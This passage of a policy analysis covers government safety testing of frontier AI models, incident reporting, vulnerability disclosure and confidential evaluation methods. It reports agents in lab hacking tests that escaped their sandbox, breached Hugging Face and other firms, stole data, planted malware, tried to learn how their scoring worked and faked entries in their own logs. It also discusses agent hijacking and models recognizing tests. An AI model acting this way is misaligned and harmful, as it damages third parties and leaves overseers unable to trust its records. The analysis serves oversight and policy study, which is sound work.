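The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 requests may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and a perfect record in 30 trials is consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. CAISI's test of openly malicious hacking requests has 30 questions, so even a perfect score would be poor evidence that a safeguard is strong, though the test can reveal a weak one.

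The limit is unreliable against determined attackers, however many trials the testers run. The formula works only if future requests come from the same mix as the test requests. But an attacker changes his request until something works, then reuses the successful version and may publish it. The model's failure rate on that version could be close to 100 percent even if its average over all earlier requests was tiny.

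CAISI's tests of agent hijacking found that a model that resists known attacks can still give way to attacks adapted to it. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI assistant that reads it will follow them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, and none succeeded. It then used a program that kept adjusting its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but gave way sooner than the American closed models.

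For this reason, the number of hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak is often more informative than a failure rate. But that number depends on the team. A safeguard that takes government testers ten hours to break might take a better team two, and attackers who already know a related trick might need only minutes.

### Models that recognize tests

All these results depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use, but some models can recognize a test and may behave better in it. Conversely, the July incident raised the possibility that an agent could mistake a real situation for a game and do things to real people that it would refuse to do if it knew they were real.

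UK AISI could not tell which of these applied. Its analysis of whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world gave "a mixed picture" and was still under way when UK AISI published its report. Clearer instructions and a closed network might largely solve the problem if Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was fictional, but if it knew that he was real, its training had failed.

Models are less likely to recognize more realistic tests, but UK AISI had opened the internet connection partly to make its test realistic. A convincing imitation of the internet would be safer but expensive to build, and a capable model might notice that it was fake.

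### Versions that change before release

A test result applies only to the version of the model and the filters that were tested, and a developer may change both before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Developers usually make these changes to improve safety, but a filter that blocks one technique can miss another, and an update to the model can weaken its refusals. Testers can quickly rerun automated tests on the final version, but they can't repeat weeks of human red-teaming after every change.

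Capability tests may also use a version of the model that customers never get. UK AISI says the configurations it used in July were not commercially available, so its results are weak evidence about what an approved customer of Mythos 5 will experience.

### Did government testing make models safer?

The repairs of 2025 are the best evidence that government testing made a difference. Testers found a specific weakness, and the company says it fixed it. But the company might have found the same weakness a week later, since developers also run their own tests and pay outsiders to report flaws. Nobody can know what would have happened without the government's tests.

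The longer time needed to find universal jailbreaks doesn't prove that government testing strengthened safeguards either. Developers had commercial reasons to strengthen them during those two years, and their methods improved, so the gains may have had little to do with the government testing that took place at the same time. In May 2026, the GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, although CAISI and UK AISI had by then been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for well over a year.

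Governments could cheaply collect better evidence of whether their tests help. When testers report a flaw, they could record whether the developer already knew about it. After the repair, a second team that had not seen the original attack could spend equal time trying to break the old and new versions. If the new version took much longer to break, and the developer had not known about the flaw, the government would have a strong case that its test had helped.

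## Incidents and software flaws after release

Some of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened inside developers' test systems, where a review before launch could not catch them. Officials depend mostly on the companies to tell them about such failures.

### What officials can learn once a model is running

California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would also require reporting, but it is only a proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that members of the public can also use California's reporting system. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the state requires developers to submit quarterly assessments of the risks from models they use internally. California's law also protects whistleblowers.

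A whistleblower can reveal an incident that the company has kept quiet, but only if an employee noticed it. Government testers can also retest a released model. Retesting may show that an update has weakened a filter, but it won't show what a research model did inside the company.

Investigators need the company's logs to examine an incident. The EU's AI Office can demand records, though developers may dispute whether its powers cover internal tests. An American developer chooses who sees its logs, except in a lawsuit or criminal investigation. Outside researchers have no fixed way to report their findings to the government. Amazon's finding about Fable reached the White House because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else.

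### How the breaches came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking exercises with GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model built to be unusually persistent. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI used to supply them with approved software. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

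Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

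OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to probe the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

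Anthropic found its own breaches by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement. Months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models had used the connection to get into the systems of three other businesses. They stole data from one and left malware in another, according to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Nobody detected the incidents at the time. Meta disclosed a breach soon afterward, but Freedman and Hadfield do not say what happened or who discovered it.

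Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is largely right about Anthropic but too strong about OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system in their evidence. They or the FBI might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. But if a victim never notices an attack, only the developer's records can reveal it.

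### What METR could and could not investigate

OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

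Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one faked entry. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they are a warning to any regulator that plans to rely on a company's logs.

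Six of the seven questions agreed in advance covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they hid what they did or worked together. The seventh, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the exercise itself had contributed to the behavior. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were out of scope, so the investigators could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, although that date fell within the period they were examining.

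The investigators could not query the research model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not access it either. OpenAI also used its right to redact and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the material.

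The investigators admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. An official with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but would need similar technical skill. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no duty to publish this much detail.

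### Why California's law did not cover the breach

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by the harm it causes. Losing control of a model, tampering with its weights or stealing them counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of mass casualties or around $1 billion in damage. No one has reported harm on that scale at Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues add that the law covers catastrophic risk from a model's behavior only when the behavior occurs outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time.

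According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators' amendments narrowed the law by limiting some types of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies therefore do not have to report trivial events, but officials may not hear about a near miss that could help them prevent a disaster.

A better definition would cover any case in which a model gains access to a computer or network its developer had tried to keep it out of, during testing or in use, even if no one is hurt. It should leave out failed attempts, because models try to cheat on tests so often that the reports would overwhelm officials.

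The deadline matters as much as the definition. Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report its discovery on 5 July that agents controlled Artifactory. California's 15-day limit would have let it wait until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour limit like the FRONTIER Act's would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials would still have had to understand the report and act on it very quickly, but they would have had a chance to ask why the tests had resumed.

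### From discovery to patch

In the same breach, AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and began exploiting it on 26 June. OpenAI's staff uncovered the attack on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. OpenAI later reported the other Artifactory flaws its agents had used, and worked with JFrog to reproduce them and check that the patches worked. One now has an entry in the CVE list, a public catalog that gives each known flaw its own number so that users can tell whether they are affected.

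This went fairly smoothly, but Artifactory remained dangerous. OpenAI had blocked the first flaw before it restarted its tests, but on 8 July agents began reaching the internet through a different one. A model that can find one flaw in a program can often find several, so users may need to install many patches in quick succession.

Someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real. Anthropic relied mostly on outside security firms to check the flaws from its Mythos scan, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Software makers usually ask for time to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the details. Once the details are out, attackers can use them against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that one of the company's machines had a recently published Linux flaw. They downloaded existing attack code, adapted it and took control of the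 machine.

American officials are struggling with the number of reports. In September, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a plan to improve the CVE list as entries surged. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes experts who were skeptical, partly because CISA had not released figures on the list's current quality. The same month, CISA stopped publishing weekly roundups of new flaws to focus on helping companies decide which to fix first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the official who helped run this work was leaving.

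### Does the government's clearinghouse work?

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Companies take part voluntarily. According to the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse should coordinate searches for software flaws, verify them, and help prioritize patches and get them to users.

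Coordinating reports through a clearinghouse could save a great deal of work. If three AI companies find the same flaw in an open-source program, the volunteer who maintains the program may have to investigate three reports. A clearinghouse could instead send the volunteer a single confirmed report, perhaps with a suggested patch.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury added a reporting tool designed to spot duplicates and help confirm flaws (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability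 Reporting*, 2026).

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. There appears to be no public evidence yet that it has. The government could show whether Gold Eagle works by publishing how many reports it receives, how many are duplicates and how long software makers take to release a patch. But those figures would leave out what is often the slowest step, getting hospitals, utilities and small businesses to install the patch.

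A clearinghouse also creates a new danger, because a list of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a hostile state. This makes the unanswered question about data protection very important.

### Disclose the flaw or keep it

An unpatched flaw can help the NSA break into foreign networks, so the agency may want some flaws left unfixed. The executive order gives the agency a role in the clearinghouse and in testing new models, so it may learn about flaws early.

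The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for government use. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from across the government. Members include the NSA and the CIA, which may want to use the flaw, and the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, which have more reason to want it fixed. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, military operations or law enforcement against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do.

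If the members can't agree, they vote. If they choose disclosure, the government should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If they keep the flaw secret, they must reconsider every year. The process has weaknesses, since the NSA runs its secretariat and agreements with private companies or foreign partners can prevent disclosure.

The government has good reasons to keep some flaws secret. A flaw in equipment that only a hostile army uses may provide valuable intelligence and put few Americans at risk. But secret flaws can leak, as one in Microsoft Windows did in April 2017, when a group published the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years. A month after the leak, the WannaCry attack used that tool to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users hadn't installed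 it.

AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because if one model can find a flaw, another country's model will probably be able to find it a few months later. A board that debates flaws individually also can't keep up with a model that finds thousands.

The executive order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it is unclear whether flaws that reach the NSA through Gold Eagle or model testing have to go through it. The simplest safeguard is for developers to tell the software's maker about a flaw no later than they tell the government. The NSA could still exploit the flaw until users installed a patch, but it could not prevent a patch just by keeping the flaw from the maker.

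### The dispute over cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. If the mathematics behind a widely used method turns out to be weak, everyone who relies on the method has to replace it, which can take years. Telling the maker about such a flaw is not enough, because no single company can patch it.

Anthropic published some findings of this kind. In July, its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company later published results suggesting that two methods designed to resist future quantum computers were weaker than expected, but not by enough to abandon them.

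Other findings stayed secret. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The day before, the NSA had publicly urged organizations to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

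Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but announced no pause. They argued that American labs are not the only ones doing research and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

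Accounts of the request still conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Two news organizations had reported a request, so officials probably asked for some kind of limit, but the public can't tell how firm it was. VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them. If so, the government's secret reviews have had consequences not mentioned in the executive order.

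Officials had a reasonable case for secrecy. A working method for breaking encryption would be one of the most damaging things a spy could steal, and users need time to replace their systems. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more engineers than most hospitals or local governments, do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027.

But secrecy makes it harder for defenders to set priorities. Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only reduce their safety margin (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Without these details, rumors spread, including claims that widely used encryption had already failed. Naming the affected standards, without the methods of attack, would help organizations decide which systems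 to replace first, though it would also show attackers where to look.

The reported request would also have deepened the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency breaks codes, and if only people who worked closely with it were allowed to look for new weaknesses, it could learn of each one before the public did. In its 2 December warning, however, the NSA urged everyone to move to encryption that the companies say is unaffected, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep these weaknesses for its own use. A civilian body such as NIST, which sets the government's encryption standards, could receive the same findings at the same time and would have no reason to leave the weaknesses unfixed.

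## How developers' secrets can be protected during testing

A developer has reason to give testers deep access only if it trusts them to keep its secrets. Laws can punish leaks, and careful testing arrangements can make them less likely.

### What developers fear to expose

A developer has several kinds of secrets, and different people would want each of them:

| Secret | Who might want it | What a leak could do |
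|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign spies, rivals, criminals | Hand over the finished model, which the thief can strip of its safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Rivals | Let them build an equally good model for less |
| Training data | Rivals, copyright holders | Save rivals the cost of collecting it, or supply evidence for a lawsuit |
| Safeguard designs | Attackers | Show them where to look for a jailbreak |
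| Release plans | Rivals, investors | Spoil a launch or enable insider trading |
| Customers' conversations | Litigants, spies, journalists | Expose private or commercial information |

Weights need the most protection because a thief can use them the same day, whereas a rival that learns how a company trained its model still has to pay to train one. Training methods are also worth stealing, but they lose value quickly as algorithms improve. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

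Developers' fear of litigants is also realistic. After the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed.

Some of what companies keep private, such as a failed safety test or a warning that managers ignored, would mainly embarrass them if disclosed and would not help a rival build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may also want to obscure which version of a model it submitted for testing, because one version may do well in evaluations while another sells better. Inspectors need this kind of information, so it should not get the same protection as the model's weights.

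Developers also expose some secrets just by selling their product. As Goyal and colleagues note, people with ordinary access can work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or use its answers to train an imitation. Testing adds to the risk only where testers see more than customers do.

### What the law already protects

A trade secret keeps its legal protection when a developer shows it to a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The law also covers theft by insiders who were allowed to see the secret. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had uploaded thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. A conviction like his may deter others, but it comes after the secret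 has been stolen.

Developers also worry that anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked how much money individual stores received from the food stamp program. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, even if the owner can't show that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. A written promise of confidentiality from CAISI is therefore valuable to a developer, and it may protect embarrassing commercial facts as well as useful ones. Since 2016, however, an agency that withholds information under this exemption must also reasonably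 foresee that publication would harm an interest the exemption protects, and courts disagree about how much this requires.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose his job and go to prison for up to a year. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defense agency from releasing the company's affirmative action reports. The Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to publish. A developer that hears of a planned release can therefore go to court first, but if an official leaks its secrets covertly, it has to rely on prosecutors to find the culprit. The act generally does not cover an agency's outside contractors, so private testers need to be bound by strict contracts.

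In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. No court appears to have interpreted the article yet. The closest precedent is *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), in which a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical trial report. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the company because it had not explained specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. If the court took the same approach to AI, a developer would have a weak case if it marked every page "confidential" instead of identifying the passages that describe its training methods.

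Besides its confidentiality and intellectual-property terms, Executive Order 14409 calls for cybersecurity measures, protection against insider risk and limits on use, according to the Federal Register text. Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access will steal or leak material. For example, Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, hoarded about 50 terabytes of government data at home over two decades and received a nine-year sentence in 2019. The limits on use could matter just as much, because the NSA also wants advanced models for its own operations. A developer could insist that officials who receive a model for testing not use it to break into foreign networks. But the order doesn't detail these protections or create rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer needs the protections written into a signed agreement.

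### Could a developer refuse on constitutional grounds?

If Congress required testing, a developer could argue that the government was taking its property. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety research. The agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may have to compensate their owner for revealing them.

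The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. From 1978 companies knew in advance from the law how the agency could use and disclose their data, so Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted on those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

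A law that let officials test a model but required them to keep the developer's secrets confidential would probably survive a legal challenge, because the developer would still have its secrets. Publishing them would be legally riskier, even if the government warned developers in advance. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. A developer could argue that permission to sell a chatbot is likewise not a special benefit, unlike permission to sell pesticide. Even if the developer won, it would usually receive money rather than an order stopping the testing.

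A developer could also object to an inspection without a warrant. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court allows surprise inspections in closely regulated industries, but it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court is unlikely to add AI while the industry has so few federal rules.

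Officials could easily meet this objection by sending a written demand, giving the developer several days to challenge it before a judge, and charging fines only after the judge had ruled. A month-long testing period leaves enough time for that, and the law could have a separate procedure for emergencies.

The third objection is that the government may not force companies to speak. It applies more to written reports than to testing, since a company can let officials run a model without expressing an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. Courts more readily accept laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. A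 demand for red-teaming results is therefore easier to defend in court than a duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous a model is.

Elon Musk's xAI raised both the property and speech objections in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law requiring developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that this would reveal trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from its competitors'. He did not accept the speech argument either. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle the constitutional questions, but it suggests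 that a developer will have to tell the judge, in private if necessary, exactly which secret a law would expose.

The three objections seem unlikely to defeat a carefully written testing law. They are more useful as a guide to writing one, which should favor confidential tests over publication and must give developers a chance to go to court.

### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest way to keep testers from leaking a model's weights is to never give them a copy. Testers can work in the developer's offices, or log in to a computer that the developer controls, and take away only their results. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to just a few members of an audit team. An AI system could summarize documents that are too sensitive for any auditor to see, but the auditors would need some way to check that the summary left out nothing important.

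Companies already share secrets in similar ways with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. But when testers work on the developer's computers, the developer has control over their work. In 2024, lawyers for the New York Times spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company had provided, and OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. A dishonest company could read the testers' files or find out which questions they planned to ask.

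When testers take information away, they have to protect it themselves. METR (2026), the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its answers. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as the name of a meeting on a room-booking screen. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because anyone who hears enough denials can work out which models they can access. These rules mostly prevent accidental leaks. METR also uses background checks, approved devices and automatic monitoring to guard against dishonest employees, but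 none of these is foolproof.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for months with roughly an employee's access. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Such evaluators might have heard about the early warnings at OpenAI that visiting investigators weren't allowed to examine.

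Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Their combined investment would average about $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's annual budget. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with major developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

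In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR similar access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead study the material privately and publish their conclusions.

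METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely state their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since the best evidence of how AI accelerates research could also show rivals how to do the same, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The loss of evidence therefore seems to depend on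 the subject as well as the depth of access.

### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. In national security testing, the questions may also contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one where each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Let *P*ₘ be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₘ the information it requires from the evaluator, and let *P*ₑ and *R*ₑ be the same two sets for the evaluator. The problem exists when *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ are both non-empty. For example, the evaluator may need to inspect the model's weights, while the developer wants to watch the evaluator's work to make sure nobody steals the weights.

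Testing a model through the developer's own service protects the weights, but it lets the developer see the test questions. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues write that it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a company had honored it. They compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software used details of the official emissions test to recognize when a test was under way. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when testers are using its model.

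Developers may be able to help improve a test if they can see it. After an early evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide much of this help without seeing the test, by giving testers more information about the model. Testers may then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they keep their independence. They could also show the developer only some of their questions.

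A neutral third party could hold both the model and the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer and the government would both have to trust the third party, which would become a very attractive target for theft.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave provides similar protection using hardware. It is a sealed part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read the data. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates to learn which program will handle their data.

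OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest writing the code and agreeing on what they would allow it to do. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

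In November 2026 a larger group reported the first such test of a company's secret model against another organization's secret questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with part of AILuminate, a private set of safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute also used the method to try its own harmful requests on the model. The procedure has five main steps:

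1. The developer publishes a mock version of the model's interface, so that the evaluator can write code that will work with it.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against the software it expects to find.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Code runs only after both sides approve it.
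5. The enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. They can black out those parts, and the software then lets the hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The developer can therefore hide how its model works but can't use the hidden code to leak the test questions.

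Enclaves used to be much more expensive. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave without a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the slower chips caused most of the rest of the increase. Newer graphics processors have built-in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that puts the enclaves' overhead below 5 percent.

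An enclave's privacy still depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to work together against the user. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud company must protect the hardware from physical attack. In October 2025, academic researchers described one such attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal an enclave's secret keys.

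The Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so evaluators who wanted to hide their questions from Google relied on Google to guard the machine. Using a neutral cloud company would solve this problem, but Google would then have to send its weights to that company's data center. For the most sensitive tests, the two sides could put the machine in a locked room that neither could enter alone.

A fixed list of questions fits easily into an enclave, but a hacking agent that works for days on a simulated network would be much harder to accommodate. Schnabl and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the available enclaves could not span several graphics processors, which the largest models require. Keeping the questions secret creates another problem, because a developer that learns only its model's overall score can't fix the specific failures. Evaluators therefore eventually have to reveal some of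 their questions and write new ones.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study ways to test AI systems when the models, data or questions must remain confidential, including for reasons of national security. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives no deadline and names no model, and CAISI does not appear to have published any such test yet.

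### Cryptographic proofs

Even a secret test doesn't show whether customers get the model that the testers examined. A cryptographic proof can show this without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a "commitment", a short piece of data that ties the developer to one exact set of weights. It can then attach a proof to any of the model's answers, and anyone can check that those weights produced the answer. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't require trust in a chipmaker.

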